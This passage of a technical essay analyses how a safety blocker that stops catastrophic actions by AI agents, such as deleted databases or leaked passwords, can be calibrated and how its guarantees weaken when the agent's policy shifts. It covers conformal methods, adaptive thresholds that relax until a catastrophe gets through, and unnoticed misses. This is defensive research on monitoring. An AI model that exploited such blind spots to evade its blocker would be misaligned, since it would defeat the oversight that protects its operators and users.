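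Finally, the old policy must sometimes take the actions in question. If it never deletes folders, β × π₀ is zero for deletions and the capped policy never deletes one either. This is safe, but the agent can't learn to do anything the old policy never did. If the old policy deletes a folder once in a million actions, a log of 100,000 actions will probably contain no deletions, and so give the calibration no evidence of how dangerous they are.

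The cap still offers some protection in that case. At a cap of 2 in the file example, the program accepts 70% of its draws, so no action can become more than 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9, times as frequent as under the old policy. The harm rate therefore can't exceed 2.9 times the old one, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. For catastrophes, this limit may be more useful than the calibration. To use it, the developer needs a good bound on the old policy's harm rate, and showing that this rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes 29,956 labelled actions, none of them harmful. The limit also compounds if the developer measures each update against the previous capped policy. After five updates with this limit, the harm rate could be about 190 times the original.

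### Ten catastrophic examples that count as one

Large weights make a log less informative, because a few records dominate the average. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 1,000 logged file actions are worth about 190 for judging the uncapped policy and about 720 at a cap of 2.

The loss is more serious when catastrophes are rare. In the running example, ten of a month's 100,000 proposed actions are catastrophic. Suppose the new policy is as likely as the old one to take each of nine of these actions, and 50 times as likely to take the tenth. The reweighted log then gives 59 catastrophic actions in 100,000, but the ten examples have an effective sample size of only 59² / (9 + 50²), or about 1.4.

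The estimate depends almost entirely on one record. If the old policy takes that kind of action once a month on average, about 37% of months will have no such action. A developer who calibrated on one of those months would estimate a rate of about 9 in 100,000 for a policy whose true rate is 59 in 100,000.

The imaginary harmful action increases the number of logged actions the developer needs. Suppose the log contains no harm, the average weight is 1 and the largest possible weight is W. The developer then needs at least W × (1/α − 1) logged actions to meet a target of α. For a 1% target, that is 99 actions if all weights equal 1, but 4,950 if W is 50. For a target of 1 in 10,000, it is 9,999 actions if all weights equal 1 and about 500,000 if W is 50. A tighter cap lowers W and therefore the number of actions needed, but it also keeps the agent closer to its old behaviour.

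### Correcting a threshold for known and unknown shifts

Other repairs adjust the blocker's threshold and leave the policy alone. If the developer knows exactly how the mix of cases has changed, weighted conformal prediction restores the usual marginal guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration example gets a weight equal to how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration set. For a blocker calibrated on catastrophic examples, the developer picks the highest threshold at which

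(weight of examples below the threshold + weight of the new case) / (weight of all examples + weight of the new case) ≤ target miss rate

If all the weights are equal, this is the rank rule used for driver alerts. The same weighting would correct the MRI system whose calibration set contained too many infants, by counting each infant scan as 0.1 and each adult scan as 1.9.

The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the same inputs are still dangerous. Prinster and colleagues add that it covers only a policy the developer fixed beforehand. A developer who compares many policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose actual risk is higher than estimated. Prinster and colleagues designed their own method to account for this selection.

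When the shift is unknown, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a bound for any weights wᵢ that the developer fixes in advance:

miss rate ≤ α + (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ + 1)

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping calibration example i with the new case changes the distribution of the data. Suppose 60 catastrophic examples come from the current version of an agent, each with a dᵢ of 0.02, and 60 come from the previous version, each with a dᵢ of 0.2. Equal weights add 10.9 percentage points to the target. Giving the older examples a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 3.6 points, but raises the lowest target the data can support from 0.8% to 1.5%.

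As with the total-variation bound for robots, the developer rarely knows these distances. The bound therefore justifies preferring recent examples, but it seldom gives operators a number they can rely on.

### Learning from misses

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs neither weights nor distances. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, state its update rule:

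next error allowance = current error allowance + γ × (α − miss)

The miss term is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The method sets each threshold using the current error allowance. With a 1% target, each catch raises the allowance slightly, and each miss lowers it by as much as 99 catches raise it. The long-run miss rate therefore settles at 1%, even if the data change unexpectedly.

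Gao, Wang and Yu used the rule to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents. After a new version of one agent came out, the forecast intervals widened by 35% within six hours, then narrowed again over two days. A wrong forecast harmed no one, and the correct score arrived soon afterwards.

With catastrophes, the same rule has three defects. It becomes stricter only after a miss, such as a deleted database. It also relaxes after every catch, so even with a perfect record it keeps raising the threshold until a catastrophic action gets through. And if nobody notices a miss, such as a leaked password, the rule receives only the catches as input and keeps relaxing.

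A guarantee on the long-run average is also weak, because a blocker that stops everything 99% of the time and nothing the other 1% has a miss rate of 1%. Convergence can be slow too. With a step size of 0.005, the bound proved by Gibbs and Candès guarantees an average within one percentage point of a 1% target only after about 19,900 catastrophic attempts, which would take 166 years at ten attempts a month. Larger steps shorten the wait but make the threshold move more after each miss.

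These defects matter much less when errors are reversible. If a spam filter lets a bad email through, the user reports it, the threshold moves, and the filter handles later emails better. The harm from the miss is small compared with the value of the correction. After an irreversible catastrophe, the correction may come too late to be of any use.

A developer could apply the rule to a second threshold that is higher than the real one and stops nothing. Suppose the blocker stops every action that scores at least 0.3, and the second threshold starts at 0.5. A catastrophic action that scores 0.4 counts as a miss for the second threshold, but the blocker still stops it. If the second threshold drifts down towards 0.3, the filter is starting to give dangerous actions lower scores. These misses warn the developer without causing harm, but they can't reveal catastrophic actions that score below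 0.3.

### Adding a margin before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a safety margin before the policy changes. In their main example, a car plans a route around a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car keeps away from a region around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the width of the region comes from earlier runs. A smaller region lets the car drive closer, but then the pedestrian behaves differently and the old runs no longer apply. Their rule for the next radius is

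next radius = radius that covered the latest runs + s × (size of the policy change)

where s is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. For each update, with 95% confidence in the calibration runs, the next policy is safe in at least 90% of runs.

With 1,000 runs per update, the method shrank the region while keeping safety at the target. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, the pedestrian left the predicted region in nearly every run during the early updates. In a second test with simulated drones, the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 metre after five. No rule caused collisions in this test, even those without a margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so it shows less about safety than the first test.

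The method needs a first policy that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly others react. Such a limit is plausible for physical movement, since a pedestrian can only accelerate so fast. A language-model agent has no comparable limit, because a slight change in training can make it switch from one command to a completely different one.

The required sample sizes would also be a problem. The calculation subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from the permitted failure rate, where δ is the chance of an unlucky calibration set and n is the number of runs. At 95% confidence, keeping the result above zero takes about 15,000 runs per update for a permitted rate of 1%, and about 1.5 million for 0.1%.

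### Testing whether the calibration still applies

Instead of correcting for a shift, a developer can test for one using conformal martingales, as Prinster and colleagues recommend. If new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, each new score is equally likely to have any rank among the earlier ones. The test consists of imaginary bets against this, starting with one unit of money. For example, a bet that the next score will fall in the lower half multiplies the money by 1.5 if it is correct and by 0.5 if it is wrong.

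Under exchangeability these bets are fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The developer can check after every case and sound an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If a changed agent's catastrophic actions all score in the lower half, the alarm sounds after eight of them.

Eight is a small sample, but it is most of a month's total in the running example, and someone has to find and label all eight. The lowest-scoring ones are also those that the blocker allowed. The developer could instead run the test on the scores of all actions, which needs no labels and can detect a change within hours. But this would raise an alarm after any harmless change in the agent's work, and could miss a change confined to ten actions in 100,000. The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that the calibration still holds, since the 5% limit applies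 only to false alarms.

### Certifying each new policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, certify every new policy before it runs. They train controllers for industrial plants and treat a whole policy as one example. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated scenarios. The procedure works as follows:

1. Search the simulator for conditions under which the policy is close to failing.
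2. Use the results to predict the probability that the policy is unsafe.
3. Add a margin, calibrated on about 500 other policies for which the correct answer is known.
4. Deploy the policy if the total is at most 5%, and reject it if the prediction alone is above 5%. In all other cases, fall back on a conventional controller.

The guarantee is that at most 10% of all policies considered are both unsafe and deployed. Like CORA's budget, this guarantee can hold even if the test is useless. For example, if only 8% of the policies are unsafe, deploying every policy meets the guarantee.

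In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods. The system reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. When operating conditions differed from the specified ones by 30%, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%, and continual recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

The guarantee assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues made their calibration policies by repeating the same training with 18 configurations and 28 random seeds. A new generation of a language model is not another draw from such a collection, and a developer who submits only the best of many candidates also breaks the assumption. Few developers could assemble enough policies anyway, because a 1% target needs at least 99, which would take more than eight years at one release a month.

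The simplest alternative is to recalibrate the blocker on fresh catastrophic examples from each version of the agent. This requires no assumption about how versions resemble one another, but it takes many examples. Limiting the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 examples per version. Over 12 monthly versions, the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong could be as high as 60%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, the developer needs 107 examples per version. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to label about 1.07 million actions every month to find them, but the agent proposes only 100,000.
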